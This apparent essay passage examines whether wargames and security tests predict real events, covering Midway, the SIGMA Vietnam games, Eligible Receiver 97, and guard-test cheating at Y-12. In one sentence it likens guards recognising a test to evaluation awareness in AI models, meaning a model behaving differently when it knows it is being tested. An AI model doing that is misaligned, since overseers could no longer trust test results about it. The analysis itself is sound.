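Even when a game included the right kind of attack, the fleet was not always ready for it. Night torpedo attacks were common in the Newport games, yet the navy suffered badly from them in the Solomon Islands in 1942–43. It had held few night exercises in peacetime because they were dangerous, and it then expected too much of radar. The games could not make up for the missing exercises, because their complicated rules gave players far more time to think than a captain has in a real night battle.

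Friedman praises the run of games for reading "like an encyclopedia of possible kinds of future warfare", but covering many kinds of war does not show which one will occur. He credits the games with a large and perhaps decisive part in the victory, pointing out that the British and Japanese navies never thought through a long Pacific campaign in this way. But three navies are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides their games.

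### Nine hits at Midway

The Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942. Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the game and served as chief umpire. When the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, an umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operation. Blue's sunken ships also returned to play in Millennium Challenge sixty years later.

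In the real battle a month later, Japan lost both carriers and two more. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an official US Navy history of the battle, gives the popular account, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, with remarkably similar results, and the umpire ruled his moves impossible.

Rob Doane, a curator, gives a different account in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). The bombers in the game flew from land. In the battle, land-based B-17s found the Japanese carriers and dropped dozens of bombs, but every bomb missed because a plane bombing from high altitude could hardly ever hit a ship that was turning at speed. The hits came from dive-bombers that flew from American carriers. On this evidence, Ugaki was right to reduce the nine hits to three, but zero would have been more accurate.

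The game therefore came close to the actual losses but got the mechanism wrong. Someone who relied on the dice would have prepared for high-altitude bombers, which turned out to be harmless. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted three dive-bomber hits on the carrier *Soryu*, two on *Akagi* and four on *Kaga*, for a total of nine, the same as on the dice. This is a coincidence, but it shows how easily someone who knows the outcome can find a match.

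Ugaki may still have run a bad game. Fuchida Mitsuo, who led *Akagi*'s air group and attended all four days, recalled that Ugaki often overruled the umpires and that every operation then succeeded without the slightest difficulty. An umpire who corrects only the unwelcome flukes will bias a game even if each correction is reasonable. Ugaki could have thrown out the nine hits and still asked how the carriers would cope if a more effective attack caught them by surprise.

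All of this rests on Fuchida's word. No records of the game survive, and no other witness confirms the story of the dice. He published it in 1951, nine years after the battle, in a book for Japanese readers who had turned against their wartime leaders. In the same book, he describes Japanese aircraft on deck and minutes from launching when the dive-bombers struck, but official records place them in the hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the surrender in 1945. Doane accepts that Japanese planners were overconfident in early 1942 but doubts that this game shows it. Nobody can establish whether anyone aboard *Yamato* took the nine hits as a warning before the battle.

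### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

For the SIGMA games, by contrast, documents survive from before the event. The Joint War Games Agency, which worked for the heads of the US armed services, ran the games in the Pentagon between 1962 and 1967, without map boards or dice. Jacob Ganz, who wrote his master's thesis on the series, describes the procedure in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded panel discussion. Teams playing governments received a scenario and replied with messages stating their political and military moves. A control team of experts then judged the results and wrote the next situation. According to the archive record of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game of 6–9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players each and two rounds of moves.

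Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, thought that bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, because it would give way before it risked losing its industry. A second game, in September 1964, tested this idea. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports the later account of Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a wider study that included the game. In his account, North Vietnam sent more troops south instead of giving in, and the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever. The wider study also warned of trouble in the United States.

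Sustained bombing began on 2 March 1965. North Vietnam did not give in, the American force grew to about 500,000 by the end of 1967, protest spread in the United States, and South Vietnam fell in 1975. The September game, played six months before the bombing began, was right on the main question of whether gradual bombing would work.

Some of the more striking matches between the games and the war are weaker evidence that the games predicted it. Ganz told the panel that the games had anticipated a landing of US Marines at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real one. That date came from the scenario the organisers gave the players, whose own moves began on an imaginary 12 April, so it was an assumption of the game rather than a result. The officials who wrote such scenarios also knew the government's contingency plans, so a scenario would seem to come true if the government later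 followed those plans.

Another quotation is missing some of its context. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) cites the game director's 1964 judgement that North Vietnam could probably absorb any amount of punishment. The full sentence refers to the punishment South Vietnam could inflict at the time by air and commando raids, which was far less than the US Air Force could inflict.

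The September game also went wrong in ways that few people mention. By its last day, the American team was planning landings in North Vietnam and had ordered air strikes on China, neither of which happened in the real war. A 1966 SIGMA game, which nobody calls prophetic, assumed that famine had weakened North Vietnam so much that it agreed to scale down the fighting.

The players were unusually senior. The American side in September included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; John McCone, the director of the CIA; and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. Kempster puts General Earle Wheeler in charge of the North Vietnamese team and calls him the army's chief of staff. But Wheeler had left that post in July, and other lists put him on the American side and his successor, Harold Johnson, on the North Vietnamese side. Kempster or his source may have confused the two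 men.

LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, all attacked the games. Schneider and Ganz report that critics complained the games gave too little weight to air power, and that McNamara objected that they put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage. These are fair criticisms of a game in which experts decide the outcomes, because a control team that expects bombing to fail can make it fail. Robert Johnson's committee had doubted Rostow's idea from the start. LeMay could also argue that the failure of gradual bombing did not refute him, because he wanted a short, overwhelming campaign against North Vietnam's most important targets. But the control team credited the Americans with destroying every target on the game's original list, and the North still fought on.

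The games had some influence, but policy did not follow them. McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that the games had made them more doubtful about bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. His question matters as evidence because he was treating the game's result as a forecast before anyone knew whether it would come true. It is uncertain whether President Lyndon Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no sign that the results got past McNamara, but Robert Johnson believed the president had probably read them.

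Disbelief in the SIGMA reports explains only part of the decision to bomb, since someone who fully believed them could still have made it. Bundy did think the results too pessimistic. But on the Hoover panel, the historian H. R. McMaster argued that the president was preoccupied with the November 1964 election and wanted advice that would let him put off choosing between war and withdrawal. Another historian, Mark Moyar, argued that the president expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be worse, because other Asian countries would follow. Robert Johnson's study offered no better strategy, and policy makers would not accept a negotiated settlement that they expected to end in a communist takeover.

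### Hindsight selection

All these stories are a selected sample. Armed forces play a great many wargames, most of which resemble nothing that happens afterwards, and people retell the few that do. The cyber exercise Eligible Receiver 97, for instance, is famous partly because real intrusions in 1998 seemed to confirm it. Because of this hindsight selection, the forecasts people remember look better than forecasts in general.

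A small invented calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a game with no insight has a 10% chance of resembling the later war by luck, and that a game with real insight has a 50% chance. If someone picks one game before the war and it turns out to match, the match is five times as likely under insight as under luck, which is respectable evidence. Now suppose that the navy plays thirty independent games and a historian afterwards looks for the best match. With no insight at all, the chance of at least one match is

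1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

With insight, the historian is practically certain to find a prophetic game, but that is only about 1.04 times as likely as it would be with luck alone. The match may be as close as before, but it now provides almost no evidence of insight.

The same thing happens inside a single game. A long report contains dozens of statements about dates, places, troop numbers and reactions, and a reader who knows the outcome can pick out those that came true. Such a reader will notice the Marines at Da Nang in the September SIGMA game and overlook the strikes on China.

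The remedy is to record beforehand which results count as predictions, and afterwards to count the failures as well as the successes. None of these cases fully meets that standard. Friedman's count is the most complete, since he looked at every surviving game and listed the misses, but he knew how the war had ended. Ball came closest to recording a prediction in advance, but he was writing about a single game that he already agreed with.

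### Do wargames predict?

Even when examples are not selected in hindsight, specialists disagree about what a wargame can establish. Robert Rubel, a former head of wargaming at the Naval War College, argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games do not predict and that their lessons are at best indicative. Like the British *Wargaming Handbook*, he accepted that a game can show what is possible and expose difficult decisions that the planners had overlooked, but not that it can show how likely an outcome is. Peter Perla, a naval analyst, had reached a similar view in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990). He argued that no two games are the same, because the players' decisions differ, and that games are better suited to studying how people decide than to calculating who would win.

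The Newport games fit this view well. Their most valuable results, such as the need to train more pilots, were problems that players had run into, and the navy could act on them without knowing exactly how likely they were. SIGMA fits it less well because Ball, though he did not need a precise probability either, treated the game as evidence that bombing would probably fail.

In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue for a more ambitious use of games, testing theories much as scholars do with experiments. The researcher runs the same scenario with many groups, randomly varies one condition among them and compares what they do. This design addresses Perla's point that no two games are alike, because chance differences between groups tend to even out as the number of groups grows.

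The SIGMA series was not a test of this kind, though Schneider and Ganz rightly stress that its findings stayed much the same as scenarios, rules and players changed. The American team relied on bombing in every game, so there were no games without bombing for comparison. The games also came from one agency and drew on the same circle of officials. If the control teams shared a mistaken belief about North Vietnam, it would have affected every game.

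Independent repetition would help with only part of the problem. If ten independent games all ended in stalemate, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of such games would do so (0.05 to the power of one tenth is about 0.74). This figure applies only to games with those rules and that kind of player. Applying it to a war means transporting the result, in the sense introduced earlier, which more runs of the same game cannot justify.

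The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Testing how officials react to a new weapon in a crisis differs from forecasting the next crisis, and the Hoover Institution reports that Schneider herself warned the audience at the SIGMA panel against judging games by whether they had predicted the future. The camps still disagree about how closely players in a game resemble the people who would make the real decisions.

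In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues, including Schneider and Ganz, examined an extreme version of this question. They had 214 national security experts play teams of American officials in a fictional crisis with China, then had language models of the time make decisions for simulated teams in the same scenario. The experts and the models broadly agreed on their overall approach but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Some of the difference depended on procedure, including whether a model decided for the team directly or first simulated a discussion among its members. These simulated discussions tended to be implausibly harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

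Newer models may behave differently. The comparison is also statistically weaker than one with 214 independent players, because the experts decided in teams and each team counts as one result. It still shows that agreement on the general course of a crisis can hide disagreement about individual decisions, including whether to use force. The experts are an imperfect standard too, since no president took part, and the SIGMA games suggest that even senior officials may not act in office on what they learned in a game.

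## Eligible Receiver 97 and the intrusions of 1998

Eligible Receiver 97 was a US military exercise in which hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, broke into real Defense Department networks. It ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. Less than eight months later, real intruders broke into the department's systems. The defenders, their computers and their procedures had barely changed in that time, so it is easier to see which results held than it is for Newport's games, which were played years before the Pacific war. The exercise combined live attacks with imaginary ones, and later accounts have often confused the two.

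### Effects achieved and effects assumed

Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, came up with the idea for Eligible Receiver 97. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, recounts that few senior officers had taken notice when hackers got into military networks, and that Minihan wanted to show them the danger. The NSA's team of 25 spent three and a half months studying its targets. Lawyers allowed it to use only commercially available equipment and software, not the agency's secret tools. The people running the networks had no warning.

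The Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, label the first phase "Simulated" and the second "Actual". The first was a tabletop game in which hackers working for hostile states attacked power grids and 911 emergency telephone lines in eight cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The scenario also included physical attacks, such as a ship hijacking. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the hijacking in one passage as acted out at sea and in another as entirely fictional.

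In the second phase the team broke into working military systems. Many computers had no password, and others had one like "12345". Team members searched rubbish bins for passwords. They got into the network of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate by phoning, claiming to be from the Pentagon's computer department, and asking for the password. On the first day they reached the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. In most places they only left a marker, but in some they altered messages, deleted files, wiped hard drives or jammed telephone lines. The team intercepted an email in which one officer told his commander that he no longer trusted his command and control. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but the team finished in four days. After-action slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997), show that technicians were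 still restoring systems weeks later.

An exercise can supply evidence for effects that the team achieves, such as the messages it altered on a working system. The blackouts, however, were assumed effects, which the organisers wrote into the story because they believed that an attack could cause them. Presenting an assumed effect as a finding only repeats what the planners already believed. Sobczak (2015) does this in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* by listing "cracked critical infrastructure systems" among the team's actions.

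An imaginary blackout can still produce a real observation if officials have to respond to it. Major General Michael Byron of the Joint Staff's policy directorate reported that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, and therefore to decide whether the police or the military had jurisdiction. That difficulty did not depend on whether the blackout was real. In his *Observation Report*, Byron also complained that the exercise gave his directorate no explicit role. Some of the confusion may have come from the exercise's design.

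The scale of the live success is harder to establish. Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the department's entire network. John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that summer, told FRONTLINE's *john hamre* (2003) that the team's success rate was only a tenth of one percent, but that this was enough to take control. The two statements are compatible. Hamre did not explain what the percentage measured, but if one attempt in a thousand worked, 3,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Hamre said that an intruder who gained full control of one machine could generally get into the rest of its network.

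In a recorded interview quoted by Martelle, Keith Abernethy, who was in charge of choosing the team's targets, said that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". The exercise may have understated the danger, as people often infer from this remark, since the team also did not use its secret tools. But Abernethy did not define the total, and nobody tried the remaining 70%, so its effects can only be assumed. Other conditions exaggerated the danger. The team had months to prepare, and NSA staff posted inside the Pentagon and at a Pacific Command building could search the bins there, which a hacker abroad could not do.

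### Solar Sunrise

Solar Sunrise was the code name for a series of intrusions into unclassified military systems between 1 and 26 February 1998. The intruders exploited a flaw in Solaris, a widely used operating system, to take full control of domain name servers, the machines that translate network names into addresses. They installed programs that gathered data and came back later to collect it. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise* (1998), a memo written that March, describes the technique as about a year old. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the military had told its administrators in December to repair the flaw, but many had not.

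At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced some of the intrusions to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which the National Security Archive (2023) describes as one of the only gateways into Iraq. The Register reported that Hamre and other officials became convinced that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The Joint Chiefs' slides rate ordinary hackers as the most likely explanation, but the slides were finished after the arrests, so hindsight may have influenced that rating.

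Investigators traced the intrusions to a house in Cloverdale, California. The intruders were two 16-year-old boys, guided by a somewhat older Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who called himself "The Analyzer". One of the boys said they had done it for the power. They had compromised at least 11 systems. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reported that these systems held military pay and personnel records. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that the intruders had reached no classified systems but had got into the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needs to send forces abroad.

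### The two compared

| | Exercise, June 1997 | Intrusions, February 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Missing or obvious passwords, and staff who gave theirs away | A known flaw that many administrators had not repaired |
| Response | Three days before the players believed in an attack, and nobody in charge | FBI alerted by 3 February, then three weeks of tracing by several agencies |
| Attribution | Very difficult | First pointed to Iraq, solved after investigators sought nine court orders |
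| Attacker and aim | North Korea, Iran and Cuba, to change US policy | Three young hackers, for the sense of power |
| Consequences | Altered messages, dead telephones and wiped drives, plus imaginary blackouts | Stolen passwords, but no known damage to systems or data |

The NSA team and the teenagers got in by different routes, but both succeeded because staff had neglected basic precautions. The teenagers had no colleagues inside the Pentagon and no NSA training, so getting in evidently did not require the team's advantages. But the teenagers did not enter the command center or change any orders, so their success does not confirm the exercise's more alarming result, that hackers could disrupt command.

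Another break-in was also predictable without the exercise. Two young Britons had broken into an Air Force laboratory in 1994, and the Pentagon received about 500 reports of intrusions in 1995, so the claim that its networks were weak, though correct, was not much of a forecast. The best confirmation came during the exercise itself, when the team found strangers with French internet addresses hacking into the same networks. Kaplan takes them for foreign spies, but an address identifies only the last machine in a chain, and reading too much into one made Iraq a suspect in 1998.

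The finding about unclear authority held up better. The Joint Chiefs concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed it, along with the lack of effective warning and the unresolved legal questions. They were judging their own exercise, but they had little reason to invent shortcomings. Byron's complaint had raised the possibility that the exercise's design caused the confusion over responsibility, but responsibility was also unclear during Solar Sunrise, when the intrusions were real. The result probably carried over partly because the network staff had no notice of the exercise and responded as they normally would. The officers in the crisis team probably did know about it, since the order that activated the team named the exercise.

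In the June exercise, the players mistook a coordinated attack for unrelated faults, while in February officials attributed the work of three young hackers to a state. Both groups erred because they could not quickly work out what was happening. The exercise may have contributed to the second mistake by giving officials practice in imagining a hostile government behind a series of break-ins, though no evidence settles this.

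The organisers assigned the attacker's identity, so the exercise could not show who would attack. Like any staged attack, it also did not measure how often real attackers would try. A second series of real intrusions, which investigators called Moonlight Maze, involved much more skilled attackers, who also behaved differently from the exercise's enemy. Hamre told FRONTLINE that they had copied huge amounts of information, hidden their identity well and entered mostly through scientific computing networks. He guessed that they were after trade secrets. Spies of this kind have good reason not to jam telephones or wipe drives, because doing so would reveal their presence.

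### The argument about the power grid

The simulated phase attracted the most criticism. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), George Smith wrote that the planners of the 911 attack imagined an email telling as many people as possible that 911 had failed, and assumed that the recipients would all call the number and overload it. Smith objected that many people had no internet access, others would recognise a hoax, and news of a real failure would more likely come from television. He also pointed out that many of those giving the warnings stood to gain from spending on computer security. Minihan, too, had wanted a larger budget for information warfare.

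Smith also argued that outsiders could not tamper convincingly with military data without inside knowledge. The live phase is some evidence against this, since the team did alter messages. But the team had months of preparation and colleagues in the building, so it was hardly the kind of outsider he had in mind.

Hamre's account of how the team showed it could attack the power grid changed. In July 1998 he said that "we made them prove that they knew how to do it". In 2003 he guessed that "they laid out a theoretical argument on how they would do it". Even a sound argument is a different kind of evidence from an intrusion, and outsiders could not check what the team had shown because the Pentagon kept the details secret.

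Other experts thought that large attacks were possible. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing (*S. Hrg. 105-614*), members of L0pht, a group of hackers, testified that a small skilled team with enough resources could shut down utilities. Peter Neumann, a computer security researcher, agreed that massive coordinated attacks were possible. NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advised the president, took a middle position. In its *Electric Power Risk Assessment*, the committee judged the probability of a nationwide blackout by hacking to be extremely low "short of a major coordinated attack", but thought that the risk of brief regional blackouts was growing. Eligible Receiver had assumed a major coordinated attack, so the committee's estimate does not contradict the exercise's scenario.

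The dispute continued in 2003, when FRONTLINE's *vulnerabilities* collected interviews about it. James Lewis, a policy analyst, stressed that the electrical system was made up of many companies that had each set up their controls differently. He said hackers attacked them thousands of times a year and had never caused a blackout. Michael Skroch of Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, said his team always got into the power companies it tested. He argued that a deliberate attack could do far more damage than the branch that had once fallen on a line and blacked out western states, although he expected any outage to last days at most. The lack of earlier blackouts is weak evidence about skilled attackers who had not yet tried. Skroch's tests show that such attackers could get in, but not whether they could then turn off the power and keep it off.

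In 2015 and 2016, hackers whom CyberScoop identifies as Russian caused blackouts by attacking Ukraine's grid. The first attack cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. It showed that such attacks can work, and its scale was closer to the brief regional outages the committee described than to a nationwide collapse. But it is weak evidence of whether the planners' scenario would have worked in Chicago in 1997, because it happened 18 years after the exercise, on another country's grid and during an armed conflict.

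### A task force

When Hamre heard the results of the exercise in 1997, he asked the assembled officers who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody could tell him. In December 1998 the Defense Department created the Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense, the first joint command for defending computer networks, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. Its commander, John Campbell, had presented the exercise's findings. After several reorganisations over the next decade or so, the task force became part of what is now US Cyber Command.

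Martelle credits Eligible Receiver with the creation of the task force, but Solar Sunrise happened between the two, and it is unclear whether the task force would have been created without it. Hamre told FRONTLINE that organisations do nothing about computer security until they experience failure, and he counted both Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise among the Pentagon's failures. In 1998 he said, "Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise." The exercise had not been enough to make administrators install the Solaris patch.

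The exercise was still useful, because the case for the task force did not depend on the exercise's scenario coming true. Someone had to be able to order a repair or disconnect a server, whether the intruder was a North Korean officer or a schoolboy. According to Kaplan, only one person in the department responded effectively during the exercise, a Marine technician in the Pacific who noticed something odd and took his server offline on his own initiative.

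## Guard tests at the Y-12 nuclear plant and the break-in of 2012

Guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sometimes knew a good deal about a mock attack before it began, unlike the network staff in Eligible Receiver. Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Private contractors run and guard the plant for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. In 2003 the guards did suspiciously well in a test, and in 2012 three peace activists reached the building that holds the uranium.

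### Four wins where the computer predicted two

A live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners simulated most attack scenarios on a computer and staged only a few with real guards. On 26 June 2003 they staged four to collect realistic data for the site's security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. The guards won all four, and the government's site manager suspected that someone had compromised the test. He began an inquiry and then asked the department's Inspector General for help.

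*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, reported that two members of the guard force who were due to take part in the test had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The order of the targets was supposed to be secret, but when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which scenario the attackers had started. They concluded that nobody should rely on the test results.

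They established that the two guards had seen the scenarios, but not how much this helped them. Nobody repeated the test with guards who had not seen the scenarios, so the guards may have won anyway, and the simulations may have been too pessimistic.

An invented calculation shows what the site manager could infer from the surprise alone. Suppose that guards without inside information had a 10% chance of winning each of the two hard scenarios, and so a 1% chance of winning both. With inside information they had an 80% chance in each, or 64% for both. Suppose also that the manager had put the chance of a leak at 5%, and the chance that the simulations were badly wrong at 15%, in which case the guards had an even chance of winning both. The three explanations then compare as follows:

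- leak: 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032
- wrong simulations: 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075
- luck: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008

After the four wins, the probability of a leak rises from 5% to about 28%, but errors in the simulations are still the more likely explanation, at about 65%. On these numbers, the manager was right to investigate but would have been wrong to assume cheating.

The four wins surprised him only because someone had recorded a prediction before the test. Without that prediction, they would have looked like the work of a good guard force. Comparing results with a prediction can still miss a leak. If the simulations had predicted four wins, a leak would have produced the expected result, and probably nobody would have looked for one.

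### What the guards described

The Inspector General's staff then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking details of tests since the mid-1980s, under a succession of contractors. The leaked details included which building and wall the mock attackers would approach, what their target was, and whether they would stage a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead.

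According to other accounts, managers replaced weaker scheduled guards with well-prepared ones or kept six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by, and trucks were parked where the defenders would need cover. Guards also reportedly disabled the sensors that register simulated gunshots, by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that an attacker could not "kill" them.

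Most of this rests on testimony alone. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but found no documents to support or refute their accounts, and the witnesses knew of none. The claim that word of the remaining targets spread among the guards after the first scenario of the 2003 test also rests only on testimony. Two of the practices have slightly more support. An official of Wackenhut, the guard contractor since 2000, had acknowledged the past use of stand-by guards, and the company had changed its procedures to prevent it. Witnesses accused two Wackenhut employees of leaking information, and one of the two said he knew of old cases of sensor tampering but that managers had dealt with them.

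Both employees denied leaking anything. They said that training and tests both concentrated on the most vulnerable parts of the site, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. This could explain why guards had practised defending the right building, but not how they could have known the number of attackers.

### How much advance knowledge helps

Airport security provides better evidence of the effect of advance knowledge, because different teams have run the same tests there. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake bombs and other banned items. For years, local TSA staff ran many of these tests on their colleagues. TSA officials became suspicious because some airports scored much higher than others on the same tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government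 Accountability Office, says that screeners did worse when a TSA contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015.

A second report with the same main title, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), compared local testers with testers from headquarters, using about 15,600 tests from 2016 to 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught more of the hidden items when local staff ran the test. The size of the gap is classified, but it exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw that screeners could recognise a test because the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always hid the item in the same bag.

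The gap stayed within the limit for checked baggage, where screeners normally work out of passengers' sight. This fits the idea that people at the checkpoint gave the tests away. But some of the gap may have arisen because the local teams assembled their own fake bombs, some of which were probably easier to find. A familiar bag could be enough to raise scores without a leaked document, just as a telltale detail of a test may be enough to produce evaluation awareness in an AI model.

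### The break-in

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, broke into Y-12. They cut through three fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. (The Sixth Circuit counted four in *United States v. Walli* (2015), perhaps including one further out.) At the building they painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and struck a corner of the wall with small hammers. When a guard finally arrived, they offered him bread. They did about $8,000 of damage, and the government shut the plant for 15 days to find out what had gone wrong.

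Rice later said that the activists had doubted they would get past even the first of the high-security fences, which they assumed was electrified, according to *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its two writers were on the staff of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had long criticised security at the site.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) recounts that the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but failed to find out why. A fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did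 not allow for this purpose because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing. The camera showed the activists, but the officer failed to notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. They told the inspectors that workers often turned up at night without warning. Site managers said there was an approval process involving the guard force, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to drive to the scene did not notice the activists until they walked up to his car to surrender.

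Routine equipment tests had missed one of the faults because the testers checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature had failed, and neither the security nor the maintenance staff knew when. The Inspector General thought that if the feature had been working, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

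False alarms had also become routine. A senior NNSA security official thought that they, and the practice of sending an officer to look whenever equipment was broken, may have made the guards complacent. The plant had been installing a more sensitive alarm system but had kept many of the old sensors. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false or nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when the new system came into use. From May 2012 to July 2014, such alarms made up more than 35% of those operators handled in an average month. Most of that period came after the break-in, when the plant was trying to reduce them, so the share in July 2012 may have been higher.

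None of this shows that the cheating in 2003 caused the failure in 2012. The uranium building was not finished until 2008, so the 2003 test could not have covered it. The test also examined how guards fought once an attack had begun, whereas in 2012 the guards did not realise anyone was there.

### Testing the alarms instead of the site

Since at least 2010, official reports had described Y-12's physical security as working as intended, and senior NNSA officials regarded the site as one of their better ones. The Inspector General found that NNSA based its high ratings on quarterly reports from its site office, which based those reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The apparent agreement between several reviewers was therefore largely the contractors' opinion repeated. A later Energy Department review, quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security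 Breach* (2014), concluded that weak oversight had "essentially blinded" NNSA's senior managers.

One assessment came from the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security rather than from the contractors. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the office found that the systems in place gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this but pointed out that the office had examined only the alarm system. The alarms did sound during the break-in, which supports the finding. The mistake was to treat a result about the alarms as a result about the security of the site.

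To stop an intruder, the sensors must raise an alarm, the guards must recognise what caused it, and they must arrive in time. The chance of success is therefore

P(stopped) = P(alarm) × P(recognised, given an alarm) × P(in time, given recognition)

Suppose, using invented values, that the new sensors detect 95% of intruders, the guards recognise 50% of the real alarms, and they stop 60% of the intruders they recognise. The guards would then stop only 28.5% of all intruders, although a test of the alarms alone would give a score of 95%. Improving one part can also make the whole system worse. If the old sensors detected only 90% of intruders but gave fewer false alarms, so that the guards recognised 60% of the real ones, the guards would have stopped 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 32.4%, of intruders. Someone who assessed only the alarms would record the new sensors as an improvement, even though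 the site had become easier to enter.

The contracts at Y-12 divided responsibility in a similar way. One company managed the cameras and sensors, and another supplied the guards. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but the Inspector General found that they had not worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

An exercise on the whole site might have revealed this, but Y-12 had not held a full force-on-force test since 2009, according to POGO staff writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They called such a test the only real way to tell whether a site can protect its material. That may be too optimistic, because a force-on-force test would have exposed the failures of July 2012 only if it had included the slow, dull period before the fighting, when an officer has to decide whether to investigate another alarm.

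### Preparing for a stronger enemy

After the break-in, an NNSA spokesman assured reporters that the guards could repel any serious attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intrusion embarrasses 'Fort Knox of uranium'*. POGO said the Energy Department had repeatedly claimed that Y-12 could hold off more than a dozen heavily armed terrorists who knew its security procedures. These public assurances were about a much stronger enemy than a few unarmed people with bolt cutters. The test scenarios are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guards had ever practised against intruders of that kind.

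A test against a strong attacker can leave out the hardest part of stopping a weak one, which is realising that there is an intruder. Guards with enough firepower to beat a strong attacker can reasonably be expected to win a fight with a weak one. But the activists got in because nobody recognised them as intruders, and training for a gun battle does not necessarily make a guard better at noticing three people at a fence. In a mock assault, the guards usually know that any intruder they see is part of an attack. At four in the morning on an ordinary night, the most likely explanation for hammering may well be a maintenance crew.

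The department's claim about terrorists may still have been true. Curry (2016), an Energy Department security official, stressed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Waste* that several more layers of protection lay between the activists and the uranium. The activists did not try to get through them, so the break-in does not show that terrorists could have stolen uranium. But the guards found out that the intruders were harmless only after the intruders had reached the wall. Armed attackers who got in the same way could have started their assault from there, and nobody knows whether the inner layers would have stopped them.

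### Contractors who help to set the test

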